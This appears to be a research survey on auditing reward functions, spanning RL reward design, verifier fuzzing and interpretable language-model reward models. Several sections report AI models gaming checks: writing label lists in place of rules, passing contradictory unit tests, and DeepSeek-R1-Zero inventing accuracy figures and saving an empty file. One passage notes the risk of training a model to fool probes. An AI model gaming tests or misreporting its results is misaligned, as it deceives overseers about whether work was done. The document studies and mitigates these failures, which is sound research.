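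*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs to find errors. In controlled tests on mathematics, code and calls to software tools, realistic bugs made verifiers accept whole families of wrong answers. Simple search and optimisation methods could exploit these bugs to get high rewards for mostly incorrect answers. The paper recommends fuzzing a verifier before training, comparing it with a stricter version, and inspecting the cases where their results differ. The same approach would suit a reward formula, which could be compared with its simplified version or a close alternative.

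Fuzzing can find errors but can't rule them out, whereas a proof can do so for a property that someone has written down. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. In early experiments the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. For example, a sorting specification that requires only ordered output would accept a program that always returns an empty list.

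A proof about a reward formula can also be of little use. If the reward is progress − 2 × collisions, a solver would easily prove that every additional collision lowers it when progress stays the same. But a robot that crashes halfway through a trip can still earn more than one that stands still. It would be more useful to prove that no trip with a collision earns more than standing still. On a ten-metre trip, the solver would reject any penalty below 10, because a robot that collides at the very end has already earned 10 for progress. Somebody has to think of that property first, and then check it as carefully as the reward itself.

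## How agents behave when trained on short reward functions

An auditor can know how much reward every possible run earns and still be wrong about which run an agent will choose. Suppose that an agent in a small maze has the reward 5 × finished + marker. Finishing earns 5 and ends the episode. The agent can instead circle for ever, passing a marker and earning 1 on every second step, starting now. Training multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so circling is worth:

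1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the discounted return from circling forever is about 5.26, which makes circling the best policy. With γ = 0.85, the return is only 3.60, and the best policy is to finish at once. The switch comes at about γ = 0.894, where γ² is 0.8. The reward formula has five nodes and its outputs are easy to work out, but the best policy also depends on γ, a training setting that doesn't appear in the formula.

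The reward function also does not contain the length of the loop. If the agent passes the marker on every third step instead, circling at γ = 0.9 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9³) = 3.69, so the agent should finish. The training algorithm matters too. Suppose an agent starts with no information about either choice, happens to try finishing first, and then repeats whatever has earned the most so far. It will always finish, even when circling is worth more. An agent that keeps trying other actions would eventually learn to circle in that case.

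Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured this sensitivity in Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each of their rewards consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 steps of training with this reward, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent an average of about 94,300 steps not hungry, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 spent about 12,600. Across 5,196 rewards, the rank correlation between performance at these two discount factors was 0.07, so a reward's performance at one barely predicted its performance at the other. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With another reward, agents spent about 139,000 of a million steps not hungry under one neural algorithm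 and about 15,000 under another.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to write the four numbers themselves. The right policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of the two needs, and 1 for having neither. With the food and water far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry but not thirsty, because the walk to the food can take nine steps. That gives the agent a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and a thirsty agent can't eat.

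Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was and ranked the numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners only had to choose between two finished rewards. They picked the better one from the numbers alone 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

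### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a reward can mislead. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the intended reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the reward used for training. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

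This means an agent could move from π′ to π and gain reward in training while doing worse at what its designers wanted. The definition depends on which policies are available. The table shows four cases for a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with rewards listed in that order. In each case, the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

| Intended reward | Training reward | Hackable? |
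|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

The training rewards are all simpler than the intended ones because they leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms. Parsimony pressure simplifies formulas in similar ways, and the table shows that whether the simplification does harm depends on the size of what it leaves out.

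Even the harmless cases become hackable if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the intended reward and 0 in training. If it instead cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it averages 0.5 under both, so its training reward rises while its intended reward falls. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal under the training reward.

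The definition is deliberately strict, so a reward can count as hackable without ever causing trouble. A robot trained on the reward in the first row would clean both the attic and the bedroom, not just half the attic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition based on a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A training reward is hackable under this definition only if it correlates with the intended reward on the reference policy's behaviour and its optimal policy does worse than the reference policy by the intended reward. If the reference robot cleans one room, a robot that cleans two is not reward hacking.

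In the best-known early case, which resembles the maze, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and others with hand-made rewards, where training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, performance on the real task rose with the training reward at first and then suddenly collapsed, so good results early in training don't rule out a later failure.

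Such failures still happen. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the reward. Most of the rewards are weighted sums. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On a benchmark with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-designed reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training caused this, the researchers scripted two simple policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark's reward does not require walking or crawling as a person would. In another task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on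 the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Unit tests and answer checkers

Language models now train on many rewards that a person can read in full, such as a few unit tests for a piece of code. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model is given trains labeled eastbound or westbound and has to find a rule for the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and tests whether every label is correct. Some models wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on, which passes the check without stating a rule. Others hid the list inside something that looked like a rule.

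To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and ran the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, used the shortcut. Models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did. The shortcut appeared 458 times in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 times in the easier half. GPT-5-mini used it 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

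Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker, because a comparison between different models can't show that the checker caused the behaviour. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains appeared midway through training and kept growing. With a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it is good evidence that training on a flawed simple reward can lead a model to exploit the flaw.

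Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison and found much less harm. Zhang trained small language models on 250 short programming exercises, rewarding one group using the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other using a different set of about a hundred. The original tests often accepted wrong programs, and in the first family of models they inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet on new exercises, the group with the better tests finished only 0.2 points ahead. The share of wrong programs that earned reward started at its long-run level and didn't grow. Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made, instead of teaching it to look for weak tests.

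*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes this as a disagreement over whether exploits are inherited from the model before training or amplified by training. Both accounts could be right in different settings. Listing names works on every train puzzle, so a model that discovers the trick once can use it on all of them. In Zhang's exercises, each weak set of tests accepts different mistakes, which don't help with the next exercise. This explanation is an inference from the two designs. Zhang's models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps.

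Three benchmarks measure how often already trained models exploit checks, without training them further. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes unit tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function for prime numbers to reject 7. Any program that passes must break the instructions, which the model was told not to do. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected value, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9% of the time.

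*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both an honest solution and an available shortcut. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In one task, the model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy, but the checking script confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a classifier file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. If auditors can read a reward function, an agent with access to the file can too, and they have to assume that it has read the rule.

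*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. The three benchmarks' rates aren't comparable because their shortcuts differ too much in how easy they are to find. Each benchmark also tested ways to reduce reward hacking, and the table gives the clearest results from the first two.

| Change | Models and tasks | Exploit rate before | After | Source |
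|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt telling the model to stop if a test looks wrong | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Similar prompt | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call for a person | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
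| Protected files, less file access and stricter checks | 13 models, tasks with tools | 6.5% | 0.8% | Thaman |

Prompts are unreliable. They almost eliminated the problem on short tasks but hardly reduced it on long ones, and in *BAITBENCH* a prompt about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 points. The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Thaman's protections barely changed the success rate, which was 83.2% without them and 82.8% with them. Exploits became more common when tasks were harder to solve honestly, so a low rate on easy tasks is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. On harder versions of the tasks, the rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not a significant change for a single model, and from 13.9% to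 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Testing a reward through behaviour

The obvious way to check a candidate reward is to train agents on it and inspect what they do. Sapora and colleagues do this during their search and use the states the agent visits as new examples. Jenner and Gleave object that a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the reward. Booth and colleagues show that good results may also depend on how the agent was trained. Of their participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. An auditor should therefore use several algorithms and discount factors, including those planned for the real training.

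Watching the agents can also mislead. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a task was done correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 for assistive robots and 0.26 for the humanoid. Contact force doesn't show on video, and speed is hard to judge when the gait is strange. Some camera angles hid the outcome from the AI judge, which scored the clips anyway. Recording forces and speeds would catch much of this, but not an exploit that the test agent was too weak to find. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that, when better optimised, cartwheeled so fast that it broke the simulator.

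An auditor can also search directly for runs that earn a high reward and ask people whether they would accept them. The scripted hopping policy is one example, and it required no training. But the result depends on the strength of the search. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. The tests were the same, so an auditor relying on the first result would have underestimated how often a stronger agent could exploit them. A search can also overstate the risk by finding runs that no trained agent would learn to produce.

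Varying the environment reveals failures that don't appear in a single setting. Moving the food and water to opposite corners revealed flaws in about a third of the experts' rewards, and renaming the trains revealed which models were only lists of labels. But each variation tests for something specific, and someone has to think of it. For example, renaming the trains would not reveal that a model relied on their order in the list.

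A learned reward's accuracy on held-out data may not reveal how well an agent trained on it will perform. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. The main reason is that optimisation takes the agent to situations that were rare in the data. A sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret, but an auditor would need to know the threshold.

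### Distances between reward functions

Another option is to compare two reward functions without training anything. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores differences due only to shaping or rescaling. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes its two stages. The first converts each reward into a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels out. The second calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

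distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The correlation also makes the distance insensitive to scale and added constants (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). In the original experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments not covered when the reward was learned.

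The distance depends on which transitions are sampled. Suppose the delivery robot's two candidate rewards, progress and progress − 2 × collisions, are compared on a sample where half of the steps make a metre of progress and half make none. Suppose also that collisions are equally likely in both halves and that the average reward is the same from every state, so the first stage only subtracts a constant. If half of the steps include a collision, the distance is 0.53. It falls to 0.19 if one in a hundred does, and to 0.06 if one in a thousand does. So when collisions are rare in the sample, a size penalty can remove the collision term and the distance between the two rewards can still be small. An auditor worried about collisions should include many of them in the sample.

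EPIC also can't detect a problem that lies outside the reward. The maze reward is at distance zero from itself, even though agents trained on it with γ = 0.85 and γ = 0.9 do opposite things. Shaped versions of the same reward are also at distance zero from each other, but an algorithm may learn much faster from one than from another.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison* points out that EPIC's first stage evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be meaningless. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has a regret bound, but a weaker one. To judge whether a reward is right, the auditor also needs the true reward for comparison, which is usually missing. Without it, as Jenner and Gleave observe, EPIC can only compare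 or group the candidates. That could still help an auditor choose two short formulas that fit the data equally well but differ most elsewhere.

### Whether a readable reward is easier to repair

Advocates of short rewards can still argue that a readable reward makes the cause of a failure quicker to find and fix. For example, Bewley and Lecue traced their robot car's odd driving to particular branches of its reward tree. In the train puzzle, once Helff and colleagues had seen the lists of labels, the cause was plain from the checker's rule, and a stricter rule removed the problem.

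Zhang's results support part of this argument. Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers to each exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The counts from this audit predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Of the 2,821 rewarded answers that the larger set rejected, Zhang confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so the audit's raw counts need checking. But the audit did not require anyone to read the tests. It needs only a reward that takes little compute to run and a better one to compare it with, and it would also work on a neural reward model.

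Attempts to fix a reward can also fail after the cause is found. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, language models wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of these tests failed on the correct patch, so training on those tests would have penalised the right answer. Half of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues explicitly noticed an error at least once before changing their reward, and they tried four different rewards on average, each with only four numbers. Even so, 53% of the final rewards failed to encode the task in every layout.

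*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well, by the true reward, as a reference policy. This guarantee is about the policies' returns and doesn't require anyone to understand the reward.

None of these studies directly compares readable and unreadable rewards. A fair test would show two groups of people the same misbehaving agent, give one group the reward as a short formula and the other a neural network with the same outputs, and measure how long each group took to find the cause and whether its fix still worked after the agent was retrained. No such experiment seems to have been published.

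## Compact formulas inside language-model reward models

The delivery robot's formula is easy to audit because its inputs are measurements anyone can check, such as progress from an odometer and collisions from a bump sensor. A chatbot's reward model instead starts from tokens, the words and word fragments of a prompt and an answer. A short formula over tokens is unlikely to distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one, so the text must first be turned into a few named quantities, such as helpfulness or politeness, usually by a neural network. The audit then depends on whether each quantity measures what its name suggests.

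A few useful quantities are simpler. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to ordinary reward models: the length of the answer, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is and how similar it is to the prompt. Length is a plain count, but toxicity and similarity still need a model to estimate them. The reward has three parts:

r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

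Here f is the list of four features, h is a long list of numbers from a neural text encoder, and w, φ and ψ are learned weights. Only the middle part is short enough to read. The last part multiplies the features by the encoder's numbers, so a positive weight on length in the middle part doesn't ensure that a longer answer gets a higher score.

The features raised ROC-AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, so the encoders had evidently missed some fairly simple information. But every version Oprea and Bâra compared kept the encoder, and it isn't clear how well a formula with only the four features would do.

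### Scores on named attributes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which calculates a reward in four steps:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters turns the prompt and answer into an internal state of 4,096 numbers.
2. A linear layer turns these numbers into 19 scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. This layer learned from eight datasets of answers with ratings for separate attributes.
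3. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, because most of the scores rose with verbosity.
4. A second network, the gate, takes the prompt and produces 19 weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted average of the corrected scores.

The reward depends heavily on the gate. In an invented example with two attributes, the gate might weight helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1 for a question about cooking, but helpfulness at 0.2 and safety at 0.8 for a question about poisons.

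| | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward with cooking weights | Reward with poison weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

For any one answer, an auditor can see exactly how the scores and weights produce the reward. But predicting the weights for a new prompt requires running the gate, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6 million parameters. The 19 scores are no easier to predict, because they depend on the whole language model.

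To correct for verbosity, Wang and colleagues chose the multiples so that the corrected scores had no correlation with it on one reference dataset. On other data, the corrected scores may still favour long answers, or may favour short ones.

There is little evidence on whether the 19 names are accurate. The post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* tested some of them on pairs of answers whose human ratings differed mainly in one attribute. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer in 95% of such pairs, but its helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer in only 67%. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, so these figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

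Li (2025) used a decision tree, which is much shorter than a gate. Li's model predicts five ratings for each answer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), subtracts one answer's ratings from the other's, and passes the differences to the tree. The tree is three levels deep, so each pair of answers takes at most three comparisons. Each leaf gives the share of training pairs in which people preferred the first answer.

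Li also fitted trees to the choices of individual language models, using human ratings as inputs. GPT-4o's tree closely resembled the human one, with helpfulness at the root and correctness below it. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had verbosity at the root. An auditor can see this difference at a glance, and because the ratings came from people, they don't depend on a neural network's estimate of verbosity. In the reward model, however, a network predicts the ratings. The rule "prefer the more helpful answer" then explains little, because most of what a reward model has to learn is what people find helpful.

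Another drawback of a tree over differences is that it compares two answers without scoring either one, and its choices can form a cycle. The larger of Li's trees has thresholds at helpfulness differences of about 0.03. A simplified tree might pick the more helpful answer if the difference exceeds 0.03 and otherwise pick the more correct one. If answers A, B and C have helpfulness ratings of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 and correctness ratings of 3, 2 and 1, then A beats B and B beats C on correctness, but C beats A on helpfulness. No reward function can reproduce these three choices, so a developer who wanted to train on such a tree would have to change it first, for example by comparing every answer with one fixed reference answer.

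### Features from a sparse autoencoder

ArmoRM and Li's trees need answers with a separate rating for every attribute, which are expensive to collect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which doesn't need these ratings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of features from a very large set, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

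Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on internal states from halfway through a language model, using ordinary web text. They then removed the model's upper half and put a linear head on the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

Each z is the strength of a feature and each w is its weight. Training on preference pairs adjusted the weights and the lower half of the model but left the autoencoder fixed. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for any one answer. Written as a tree, the sum for one answer can have up to 767 nodes, which is very long by GP standards.

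GPT-4o named the features afterwards by describing what the passages that activated each one had in common. A feature named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one named for ethical considerations has a positive weight, as one would hope.

The examples printed with the names are less reassuring. One of the three passages for the "ethical considerations" feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature often responds to such closing lines, a chatbot could earn reward by adding them. A sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

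They also tested whether they could steer the reward by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely tied to safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Since the reward is a sum, changing a weight can affect only the answers in which its feature is active. The test therefore shows that this feature is active mainly in preferred answers to safety prompts, but not what would happen to a language model trained on the altered reward.

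### Probing for safety features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine existing reward models instead of building a new one. They started with two models, of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. For each of 16,384 features, they added up its activity in the preferred answers (a⁺) and in the rejected ones (a⁻), then calculated:

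s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

C, the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features, stops features with very little activity from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

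C also makes rare features hard to find. Suppose C is 1,000. A common feature with a total activity of 3,000 in preferred answers and 1,000 in rejected ones scores 0.4. A rare feature that appears only in rejected answers, with a total activity of 10, scores only −0.01. The method could therefore miss a rare hazard, for much the same reason that a size penalty can delete the robot's collision term.

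The top-ranked feature shows why a name is not enough to establish a feature's role. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of 0.59 is positive, which means it is more active in preferred answers. Unless the printed score is missing a minus sign, the name suggests the opposite of the feature's role. The feature may respond to safe answers that mention harmful content while refusing to help with it.

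The 32 features nevertheless contain information. Shi and colleagues used them to score the preference pairs, removed the 4% that scored worst for safety, and trained new reward models on the rest. Safety scores on RewardBench rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. The feature names don't have to be exactly right for this use, because the sign of each feature comes from the data.

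### Probes and written rubrics

A probe is a small model that predicts one property from another model's internal state. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, the model is asked whether to keep, retract or correct it. Separate probes then estimate whether a retraction or correction succeeded. All the probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model.

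The reward for a retraction or correction is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly legible and relevant correction with a probe score of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a correction with a probe score of 0 earns nothing, however well written it is. In the robot's formula, by contrast, enough progress makes up for any number of collisions. An auditor can read the product formula quickly, but can't tell from it why a probe gave a particular score. The formula also omits part of the training objective, because Prasad and colleagues added an adjustable term to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40.

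The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from fixing the claims themselves.

A different kind of grader, the original Gemma model, scores legibility and relevance by following written instructions, which form a simple rubric. A longer rubric for medical answers might give 3 points for stating the correct dose and 1 point for explaining when to see a doctor. Rubrics are the most readable of these designs because their inputs are sentences and their total is usually a short sum. However, it is hard to see how the grading model applies each sentence, and it may give the 3 points for any dose that looks plausible.

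Prasad and colleagues didn't compare their rubric with an ordinary reward model, and their main results combine the rubric with the probes. They did compare the probes with a readable alternative, Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its retractions and corrections. When each method chose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The more readable grader was clearly worse in this case, evidently because the model's internal state contained information that its written ratings didn't.

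Training against a probe also risks teaching the model to produce internal states that fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't change the internal states the probes read. This worked in their experiments, though they caution that it might fail with more training.

### Accuracy against ordinary reward models

The readable reward model's published benchmark scores are slightly higher than those of the less readable one. RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench, and scores on the two are not comparable.

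| Design | Benchmark | Readable model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters (Wang and colleagues) | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Decision tree, 27 billion parameters (Li) | RewardBench | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Decision tree, 8 billion parameters (Li) | RewardBench | 94.5 | 93.1 |
| SARM, 4 billion parameters (Zhang and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of readability, because ArmoRM and the trees started from the ordinary models in the table and were then trained on additional ratings and preferences. ArmoRM's improvement was also uneven. Its score rose from 86.4 to 97.3 for reasoning but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 for easy conversations.

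Zhang and colleagues compared SARM with a separate 8-billion-parameter model, using that model's score from the public leaderboard. The fairest comparison would have been with their own halved model fitted with an ordinary head, but they didn't report one. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2, below ArmoRM's 66.5 on the same benchmark.

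Making the last step readable reduces accuracy only slightly. This shouldn't be too surprising, because an ordinary reward model already ends in a linear formula, though one with thousands of unnamed inputs. The language model underneath does most of the computation in every design in the table, and none of the designs makes that computation readable.

### Whether a linear head explains the score

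The reward-lens study by Nadaf tested a version of the idea that a linear and exact last step can explain the whole model. It used ArmoRM and an ordinary reward model from Skywork, each with 32 layers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feedforward block to the internal state, so the final score splits into 64 contributions, plus a small remainder from the input and a constant.

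Nadaf calculated contributions for about 695 preference pairs per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In both models, the last feedforward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of the first three groups. Someone looking only at the contributions would conclude that the last few layers determine the score.

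Nadaf tested this by swapping each component's output between the preferred and the rejected answer. Doing this for all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, so the test covered only one pair from each of three groups. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its causal effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
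| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of these six numbers are statistically significant, and all three are negative, whereas they would be close to 1 if contributions were a good guide to causal importance. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feedforward block contributed the most, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first feedforward block's output moved the score by 30.3 points, although its direct contribution was unremarkable.

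A small invented model shows how this can happen. An early component adds 1 to the score. A late component multiplies the early component's output by 5 and adds the result, bringing the score to 6. If the late component outputs nothing, a backup does the same calculation. The early component therefore contributes 1 and the late one contributes 5. But removing the early component lowers the score by 6, because the late component and the backup then have nothing to multiply, while removing the late component leaves the score unchanged.

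SARM's reward head has named inputs. Its negative weight on harmful advice means that more of this feature lowers the score if every other feature stays the same. But editing an answer usually changes many features at once, so the weight alone doesn't determine whether a more harmful answer scores lower. To find out, an auditor has to edit some answers and rescore them.

Nadaf found that moving Skywork's internal state in a direction labelled "agreement" steadily raised the score, which might suggest that the model rewards flattery. But when Nadaf compared flattering answers with plain ones, the model gave the flattering ones lower scores. Nadaf made only two such comparisons, so it's unclear which result better reflects how the model treats flattery.

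The study's swapping test used only three pairs per model, too few to establish how large the mismatch usually is. Replacing the output of an early layer may also change most of what the model has extracted from the text, so a large effect there doesn't mean the layer contains the preference. By default, Nadaf's software replaces ArmoRM's gate with a plain average of the 19 scores, which may have affected the result for that model.

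Most importantly, the 64 components are layers of a network, whereas SARM's inputs are named features. Nadaf lists splitting the score by autoencoder features as a future experiment. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* tried this earlier on another preference model, but couldn't explain all of the differences in reward. SARM avoids this gap because its head has no other inputs, but that doesn't make the features easier to understand.

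### What parsimony pressure could do

None of these designs uses parsimony pressure. Li caps the depth of the tree. SARM limits how many features are active for one answer, but the whole formula can use tens of thousands. The closest work in GP is probably REvolve, in which Hazra and colleagues used human judgments to evolve reward programs, but those programs score tasks such as simulated driving, where the inputs are measured. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to run GP or symbolic regression on language preference pairs, though very recent work may exist. The two uses suggested here are therefore untested.

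One way to build a compact formula is to choose a small set of features by adding a penalty to the preference loss for each feature with a nonzero weight. A small set could be fairly accurate, since *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely studied datasets. But one of its example concepts is answering in several paragraphs with headers, so a short formula built from such concepts might predict people's choices well and also teach a chatbot to put headers on every answer.

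As with the robot's collision term, the penalty would remove features for rare dangers. If a feature for bomb-making instructions lowers the loss by 1 on one pair out of 10,000, it lowers the average loss by 0.0001, and any larger penalty per feature would delete it.

The other use is to evolve a small formula over attribute scores. A developer could run the neural network once on every answer, store the scores, and let GP search for a formula that predicts people's choices. Such a formula might replace ArmoRM's gate, for example:

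helpfulness + 2 × risk × safety

Here risk is a score from 0 to 1 for how dangerous the prompt is. With the scores from the cooking and poison example, the full answer gets 0.8 and the refusal 0.2 when risk is 0, and they get 1.6 and 2.0 when risk is 1. The refusal scores higher once risk exceeds 0.6. This formula has seven nodes, and an auditor could find that threshold by hand, which is impossible with the gate. But the risk score would have to come from another neural network, which someone would also have to check.

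Parsimony pressure based on node counts would also tend to favour the broadest and vaguest inputs, which are the hardest to verify. A helpfulness score counts as a single node, even though a network with billions of parameters computes it. A formula that lists specific virtues, such as correct facts and clear steps, needs more nodes and often predicts people's choices no better. A developer could counter this by giving more weight to inputs that are harder to check, perhaps counting the length of an answer as 1 and a learned helpfulness score as 10. Choosing the weights would be a matter of judgment.

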